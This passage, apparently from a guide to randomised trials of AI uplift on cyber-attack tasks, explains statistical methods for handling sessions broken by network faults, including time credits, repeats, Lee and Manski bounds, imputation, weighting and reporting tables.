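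If a qualifying fault hits a mixed sitting, the team can drop the whole sitting, which removes people from both arms. The What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education research for the US government, allows researchers to drop whole randomised blocks unless the reason could depend on which arm people were in. If skilled AI users overload a shared host, for example, dropping the crashed sittings would tend to remove the more skilled AI users and leave the AI arm weaker than the control arm, even with equal numbers in each.

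### Time credits

It is better to extend a disrupted session on the day than to correct for the disruption afterwards. If the mail server is down for 25 minutes and the participant can then continue, adding 25 minutes nearly recreates a session without the fault. In the earlier example, where a quarter of each arm lost two hours of an eight-hour session, the delays raised the difference in completion rates from 7 points to 11. Restoring the full two hours would bring it back to about 7. If the building's closing time allowed only one extra hour, 87 per cent of the control arm and 96 per cent of the AI arm would finish, a difference of 9 points.

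Crediting participants for time lost to an outage can still favor the AI arm, because people can keep working while the clock is stopped. If the network is down but the chatbot is not, AI users can plan their next steps and have the chatbot write the next script, while control participants can read and think but have no chatbot to write for them. The fairest pause stops all work on the task in both arms and cuts off access to the chatbot and the web. Staff also need to restore the participant's progress, since extra time is little help to someone who has to break into the first five machines again. Saving a snapshot of the range every hour limits that loss, though taking snapshots may slow the machines.

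### Repeats

When a crash destroys a session, the team may want to invite the participant back, but that person now knows the layout of the network, and perhaps a password or the first half of the route. Suppose that 40 per cent of people succeed on a first attempt and 60 per cent on a second, with or without AI. Faults end 20 per cent of sessions in each arm. Every affected AI user gets a repeat, but only half of the affected control participants do, perhaps because staff offer one only to people who complain. The rest count as failures. The success rate is then 44 per cent in the AI arm and 38 per cent in the control arm, an apparent uplift of 6 points caused by the unequal repeats.

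Offering a repeat to everyone whose session broke would give a success rate of 44 per cent in both arms, but only because the fault rates are equal. If faults end 20 per cent of AI sessions and 5 per cent of control sessions, the same rule gives 44 and 41 per cent. The arm with more faults benefits because more of its members get a second attempt at a network they have already seen. People can also decline to return, and those who were doing badly may be the least willing to come back. Between attempts, a control participant could ask a chatbot about the machine they had struggled with.

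Repeating a broken session on a different version of the network reduces the advantage of having seen the network before, as in a crossover trial. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, describes such paired versions for its SaikoCTF study of attackers. A team could choose at random which version each person attacks first and keep the other in reserve. The participant would still have had extra practice with the tools, so the first attempt should remain in the data and the main analysis should not treat the repeat as a first attempt. Repeats are more useful for checking whether a broken session would probably have succeeded than for replacing its result.

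### Replacement participants

Replacing people whose sessions broke with new participants, who have not seen the network, restores the sample size but can leave the bias in place. In the example where only skilled AI users crash the range, suppose the team keeps recruiting until 100 people in the AI arm have finished without a crash. Each new group loses skilled people at the same rate as the first, so the success rate stays at 35 per cent. The larger sample also narrows the margin of error, which makes the false result look more convincing.

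If the team repairs the host before the replacements arrive, the bias shrinks but does not disappear. Half of the 20 replacements would be skilled, so about eight of the 20 would succeed, and the AI arm would have 36 successes out of 100. The 20 people they replaced were all skilled, and 12 of them would have succeeded.

Putting replacements straight into the arm with the vacancies is also a problem because they were not randomly assigned. Someone who volunteers in January for a place known to include free AI access may differ from someone who signed up in September without knowing which arm they would join. WWC treats a trial as compromised if its analysis includes people or schools that the researchers did not randomly assign. A cyber team that needs more data should fix the fault and run a complete new sitting, with fresh volunteers randomly divided between both arms, and keep the people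 from the broken sitting on record.

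## How can sensitivity analyses show whether a result survives the failures?

A team can extend or repeat only some of its broken sessions. For the rest, it has to assume how the participants would have done on a working network, and nobody can check that assumption. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion depends on them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires such analyses.

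This invented trial will serve for all the methods below:

| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 80 |
| Broken sessions | 12 | 4 |
| Intact sessions | 68 | 76 |
| Successes in intact sessions | 34 (50 per cent) | 26 (34.2 per cent) |

A session counts as broken if the participant lost more than 30 minutes to a fault. One of the 12 AI users with a broken session finished the task anyway, and whether that success counts depends on the estimand. Medical researchers faced the same question when Covid-19 disrupted their trials. In *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials*, Cro, Morris and colleagues (2020) suggest that researchers who want to estimate a treatment's effect in a "pandemic-free world" should treat affected results as missing, even if they were recorded. A cyber team that wants to know the uplift on a working network would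 likewise treat the results of all 16 broken sessions as missing.

Excluding the broken sessions gives an uplift of 15.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 31.8. Counting them all as failures gives 10.0 points, and counting every result as it happened gives 11.3.

### The best and worst cases

The simplest check assumes nothing about the missing results. In the worst case for AI, all 12 AI users would have failed on a working network and all four control participants would have succeeded. The success rates would be 34 of 80 for AI users and 30 of 80 for controls, an uplift of 5.0 percentage points. In the best case, the 12 would have succeeded and the four would have failed, which gives 46 of 80 against 26 of 80, or 25.0 points. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

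The gap between the limits is always the sum of the two failure rates, here 15 + 5 = 20 points. A team can therefore work out before the trial how much failure it can tolerate. If 30 per cent of sessions broke in each arm, the limits would be 60 points apart and would rarely support a conclusion.

Assuming extreme values for missing results works tolerably well when the outcome is success or failure, because a missing result can only be 0 or 1, but it works badly for outcomes with a wide range. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, used a randomised trial of Job Corps, a US training programme, to study whether it raised wages. Four years later, about 40 per cent of participants had no job and therefore no wage to compare. Filling in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values gave an effect between −75 and +80 per cent.

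### Trimming the arm with fewer failures

Lee's solution was to add one assumption about who goes missing. In a cyber trial, it would be that AI access can break a participant's environment but can never prevent a failure. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Anyone in the AI arm with an intact session would also have had one without AI. All 68 are therefore people whose environment survives in either arm.
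2. The 76 intact control sessions are a mixture. Because randomisation made the arms alike, about 68 of them belong to the same kind of people, and the other 8 belong to people whose environment would have broken if they had been given AI.
3. Nobody can tell which 8 those are, so the team tries both extremes. If all 8 succeeded, removing them leaves 18 successes in 68, or 26.5 per cent. If all 8 failed, 26 successes in 68 remain, or 38.2 per cent.
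4. Subtracting these from the AI arm's 50 per cent gives an uplift between 11.8 and 23.5 points.

The bounds are narrower than the extreme cases, but they describe only people whose environment would survive whichever arm they were in. For Job Corps, where training had made people more likely to have a job, Lee dropped about 7 per cent of the wage observations in the trained group. The estimated effect on wages after four years was between −1.9 and +9.3 per cent, a range one-fourteenth as wide as the one from the extreme cases.

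In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) used the method on a much larger imbalance. They gave 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap the same AI assistant. Half the pairs could use it as they liked, while the others had to discuss the task in a video meeting and have the AI draft a document from the transcript. Only 4.1 per cent of the first group failed to produce a document, against 26.8 per cent of the second. The documents the second group did produce scored 5.0 points lower, out of a possible 22, than the first group's. Trimming gave bounds of −7.0 and −3.3 points on this difference, so selective loss alone could not explain the lower scores. But the first group all worked in the morning and the second all worked in the afternoon, and trimming cannot correct for any effect of the time of day.

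Information collected before randomisation can tighten the bounds. Suppose that each arm of the invented trial had 40 novices and 40 experienced participants:

| | AI arm: successes in intact sessions | Control arm: successes in intact sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 9 of 30 | 3 of 38 |
| Experienced | 25 of 38 | 23 of 38 |

The extra breakage in the AI arm is all among novices, so the 8 sessions to trim must come from the 38 control novices. Only three of those novices succeeded, so trimming can remove at most three successes. The upper bound falls from 23.5 points to 16.2, while the lower bound stays at 11.8. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) formalizes this trimming within groups, and *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) uses machine learning to incorporate participants' characteristics. With binary outcomes, how much this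 narrows the bounds depends on finding a group in which nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails.

### If AI users can repair faults

The assumption behind the trimming is doubtful in a cyber trial, because a chatbot may help someone restart a crashed service within minutes. Suppose that in each group of 80, 12 people would break their environment only if they had AI, and four would have a fault that they could repair only with AI. The trial would record 12 broken sessions in the AI arm and four in the control arm, the same as before.

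The 68 intact AI sessions now include four that participants repaired. If those four all succeeded, participants whose environment would survive in both arms succeeded in 30 of 64 cases with AI. If the 12 control participants who would have broken their environment with AI all failed, the figure for this group without AI is 26 of 64. The true uplift for the group is then 6.3 percentage points, well below the supposed minimum of 11.8.

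Lee calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" from the outcomes and failure counts alone, but describes bounds that don't need it if the shares of intact sessions in the two arms add up to more than 100 per cent. The team trims both arms, removing up to four AI sessions and up to 12 control sessions, and gets a range of 6.3 to 31.3 points. That range is wider than the extreme-case range and covers fewer people, so a team with a pass-or-fail outcome and few broken sessions might as well use the extreme cases. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) uses a weaker, probabilistic version of the assumption and adds another about the shape of the outcome distribution.

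Changing the definition of "broken" is often easier. If a session counts as broken once a qualifying fault starts, however quickly the participant recovers, repairs no longer change the session's category. But more sessions then count as broken, which widens the extreme-case bounds, and AI could still prevent some faults from starting, for example by suggesting a lighter scan.

Equal failure rates can be especially misleading here. If the assumption holds and both arms lose the same share of participants, there is no bias and nothing to trim. In the earlier example, 20 skilled AI users and 20 unskilled control participants crashed the range, so trimming would remove nobody and return the false effect of −10 points as if it were exact. Lee suggests comparing the backgrounds of the people who remain. That would have revealed the problem in the example, because 30 of the 80 remaining AI users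 were skilled, compared with 50 of the 80 remaining control participants.

### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis starts from the conclusion and asks how different the broken sessions would have to be to overturn it. If *a* of the 12 broken AI sessions and *c* of the four broken control sessions would have succeeded, then

*uplift* = (34 + *a*)/80 − (26 + *c*)/80 = (8 + *a* − *c*)/80

The uplift reaches zero only if *c* exceeds *a* by eight, and only four control sessions broke, so no set of missing results can reverse the direction of the effect in this sample. Statistical significance depends much more on the missing results. If the filled-in results are treated as real, the uplift is significant in an ordinary test only if *a* exceeds *c* by at least five.

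As the assumptions about missing data become less favourable, a result usually loses statistical significance before the estimated effect reaches zero. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with patients' questionnaires, gives a simulated example. The treatment effect lost significance when the missing patients were assumed to be about 4.7 points worse than predicted, and it reached zero at 7.2 points.

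Zero may be the wrong limit to test when the result will inform a decision about an AI model. If a government cares about an uplift of 10 points or more, the estimate falls below that limit only if fewer than about 11 per cent of the broken AI sessions would have succeeded, assuming that the broken control sessions matched the intact ones. The fault log helps to judge whether such a low success rate is plausible. If most of the 12 sessions had passed the step where unsuccessful people get stuck, 11 per cent is too pessimistic. If they had made no progress for hours before a very large scan crashed the host, it may be about right.

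Drug trials often vary the assumptions for both arms at once. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes such an analysis in the evoke and evoke+ trials, where researchers planned to make the filled-in results progressively worse until the conclusion changed.

### Filling in results and reweighting people

Instead of trying every possibility, a team can predict the missing results from the ones it has. Doing this only once is a mistake, because the test then treats the 16 guesses as observations. If the team predicts, in line with the intact sessions, that 6 of the 12 AI users and 1 of the 4 control participants would have succeeded, the uplift is 16.3 points and the p-value is 0.035. The p-value was 0.053 with the broken sessions excluded, so it has fallen without any new data.

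Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the gaps many times, with random draws that also reflect uncertainty about the success rates themselves. The team analyses each completed copy, averages the estimates and combines their variances. With *m* copies,

*total variance* = average variance within copies + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between copies

In the example, the second part adds about 12 per cent, which brings the margin of error back to roughly what it was with the broken sessions excluded.

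Imputation is more useful when the team knows something about the people whose sessions broke. In the table by experience, 10 of the 12 broken AI sessions belonged to novices, who succeed less often. Filling in those 10 results at the novices' success rate and the other two at the experienced users' rate lowers the uplift to 13.7 points. Weighting, which corrected the earlier example where only skilled AI users crashed the range, gives the same result here. Among AI users with intact sessions, each novice counts as 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 people and each experienced user as 40 ÷ 38 = 1.05, which restores both groups to their original size.

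Both methods assume, as in that example, that people with broken sessions would have done as well as similar people in the same arm. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* that no test can establish whether this kind of assumption holds.

Cro and colleagues explain that imputation can use information from after randomisation, such as the step a participant had reached before the crash, without adjusting the treatment effect for it. An ordinary adjustment for that step would subtract part of the uplift, because AI may have helped the participant reach it. Weighting needs a model only of the chance that a session stays intact, not of the outcome. Zhao, Ding and Li (2023), in *Covariate adjustment in randomized experiments with missing outcomes and covariates*, show that in large samples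 weighting is at least as precise as an unadjusted analysis, a guarantee that regression adjustment loses when outcomes are missing. In small trials, weighting can still be unreliable if a group has very few intact sessions, because each one would count as ten if only one in ten survived.

A chatbot outage calls for a different prediction, because participants who lose the chatbot may perform like people who never had it. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* describes a method called "jump to reference", which fills in their results using data from the control arm. If all 12 broken AI sessions were chatbot outages and were filled in this way, the uplift would be 13.4 points. The method suits a trial that counts ordinary outages as part of AI access.

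Rubinstein and colleagues' own method suits trials with a poor fault log, because the team only has to know the largest share of failures that could have been related to ability. If that share is half in each arm, and we assume the other half of the broken sessions resemble the intact ones, the uplift lies between 10.4 and 20.4 points.

### Choices that can be abused

So far, 30 minutes of lost time made a session broken. Other limits would be just as easy to defend:

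| Time lost before a session counts as broken | AI arm successes | Control arm successes | Uplift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 minutes | 33 of 64 | 23 of 71 | 19.2 points | 0.02 |
| More than 30 minutes | 34 of 68 | 26 of 76 | 15.8 points | 0.05 |
| More than 60 minutes | 35 of 73 | 26 of 77 | 14.2 points | 0.07 |

The 15-minute limit excludes nine more people, and the result becomes significant mainly because three of the five control participants among them had succeeded. Those three lost less than half an hour and still finished, so it is hard to justify excluding them except by citing the rule. A team that saw the results before choosing a limit could easily convince itself that 15 minutes was the natural choice.

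Farach and colleagues show how much a cut-off can matter. In a second task, they compared two kinds of AI training and found no significant difference in average scores (p = 0.223). About two-thirds of the documents had received full marks, so the researchers compared the share of perfect scores instead. That difference was significant (p = 0.022), but it was no longer significant when they used a cut-off of 17 out of 20 (p = 0.131). They state that they chose the cut-off afterwards. Many people in both groups had failed to submit anything, and the trimming bounds for the difference in the share of perfect scores ran from −10 to +31 percentage points.

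The choice between dropping a session and dropping its whole block gives the team similar freedom. Suppose the 160 people attended 16 mixed sittings of ten. In one sitting, a failed host broke four sessions from each arm. The other eight broken sessions, all in the AI arm, were spread over eight other sittings. Under the earlier rule for mixed sittings, the team can drop the sitting with the failed host if the host failed for a reason outside the trial. That leaves 75 people in each arm. If the two people with intact sessions in the dropped sitting both failed the task, the extreme-case bounds narrow from 5.0–25.0 to 10.7–21.3 points. Dropping every sitting with any broken session would break the rule, since the eight scattered failures may have come from AI use. It would also remove 90 people and raise the standard error by more than 40 per cent.

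Cro and colleagues recommend reporting every criterion researchers use to decide which data are affected. Publishing several versions of the analysis also protects readers, because honest analysts often disagree about the size of an effect even when they agree about its direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34 per cent came close to the original estimate.

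### Crashes and completion times

Kaplan–Meier curves can include people whose finishing time is unknown. If someone is still working when observation stops, the analysis "censors" them: it uses their record up to that point and assumes they would then have progressed like everyone else still working. That assumption is reasonable for a random power cut. Rubinstein and colleagues note that analyses of time-to-event data often make this assumption, and a crash can easily violate it.

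Censoring people whose environments crash can bias the result in either direction. Suppose that AI makes no difference and that 40 of 100 people in each arm would finish in the fourth hour, while the rest never would. In the AI arm, 20 of the 40 crash their environments just before finishing by starting a heavy password-cracking program. If the team censors them, 20 of the remaining 80 people finish, so the curve shows 25 per cent finishing with AI and 40 per cent without, a false loss of 15 points. If the team instead censored 30 people who crashed but were never going to finish, 40 of the remaining 70 would finish, and the curve would show 57 per cent with AI, a false gain of 17 points.

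A team can also calculate extreme cases using restricted mean time. Someone whose environment crashes five hours into an eight-hour session would have finished between the fifth hour and the limit, or not at all, which counts as eight hours. Each such person's time is therefore uncertain by up to three hours. With two arms of 80 people, 12 crashes in one and four in the other, all at the fifth hour, the bounds on AI's average lead are 36 minutes apart. That range is wide compared with the one-hour lead in the earlier example, but a team could still learn something from it.

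Trimming can also help with speed-ups among people who finish, such as those Aguirre and colleagues reported, because finishing times, like wages in Lee's study, exist only for some participants. In the earlier invented trial with 40 novices per arm, 17 finished with AI and 10 without. If AI never stops anyone from finishing, seven of the 17 finished only because they had it. Comparing the arms once without the seven fastest AI finishers and once without the seven slowest would give bounds on the speed-up for people who would finish either way. The bounds would be wide because each comparison discards two-fifths of the AI finishers.

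### Adding sampling error

The extreme cases of 5.0 and 25.0 points cover only the uncertainty about the 16 broken sessions, so the fact that both are positive does not prove that AI helped. Another 160 volunteers would produce different results even if every machine worked.

One remedy is to extend each bound outwards by 1.96 standard errors, which gives −10.2 to 39.9 points. For researchers who want to know the effect itself, Lee recommends a slightly narrower interval developed by Guido Imbens and Manski. When the bounds are far apart, the true uplift can be close to only one of them, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side. Extending each bound by about 1.65 standard errors is then enough, which gives −7.7 to 37.5 points.

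Trimming adds uncertainty because the number of people to trim is an estimate. With 12 broken sessions against four, the number trimmed in the example, 8, could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 15. Allowing for this widens the trimmed range from 11.8 to 23.5 points to −2.9 to 39.2. In the Gap experiment, by contrast, the bounds on document scores ran from −8.7 to −1.6, staying below zero even with sampling error.

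A larger trial reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the uncertainty from broken sessions. With 1,600 people and the same rates of failure and success, the extreme cases would still be 5 and 25 points, but the interval around them would run from about 1 to 29 points. The team could then say that AI helped without assuming anything about the broken sessions. To narrow the range much further, the team would need a more reliable network.

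### A table for the trial report

A trial could report its results in the form below. The team would choose the main analysis and the 30-minute limit before the first session and publish every row whatever the results. The first row treats breakage as an outcome, as Farach and colleagues did with missing documents. In this example, only the 15-minute limit gives an interval for uplift that excludes zero, so publishing that row alone would give a false impression of certainty.

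| Analysis | Assumption about broken sessions | Result in points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions broken: AI arm minus control arm | None | 10.0 | 0.8 to 19.2 |
| **Main analysis:** uplift, weighted by experience | Like intact sessions of people with the same experience in the same arm | 13.7 | −0.6 to 27.9 |
| Broken sessions excluded | Like intact sessions in the same arm | 15.8 | −0.2 to 31.8 |
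| Same, with a 15-minute limit | Same | 19.2 | 2.8 to 35.6 |
| Same, with a 60-minute limit | Same | 14.2 | −1.4 to 29.8 |
| Results as they happened | None, but the uplift includes the effect of faults | 11.3 | −3.7 to 26.2 |
| Broken sessions counted as failures | None would have succeeded | 10.0 | −4.9 to 24.9 |
| Trimming bounds, for people whose environment survives in either arm | AI can cause breakage but never prevent it | 11.8 to 23.5 | −2.9 to 39.2 |
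| Extreme cases | None | 5.0 to 25.0 | −7.7 to 37.5 |
| Tipping point for an uplift of 10 points | Broken control sessions like intact ones | Reached if about 11 per cent of broken AI sessions would have succeeded | Not applicable |
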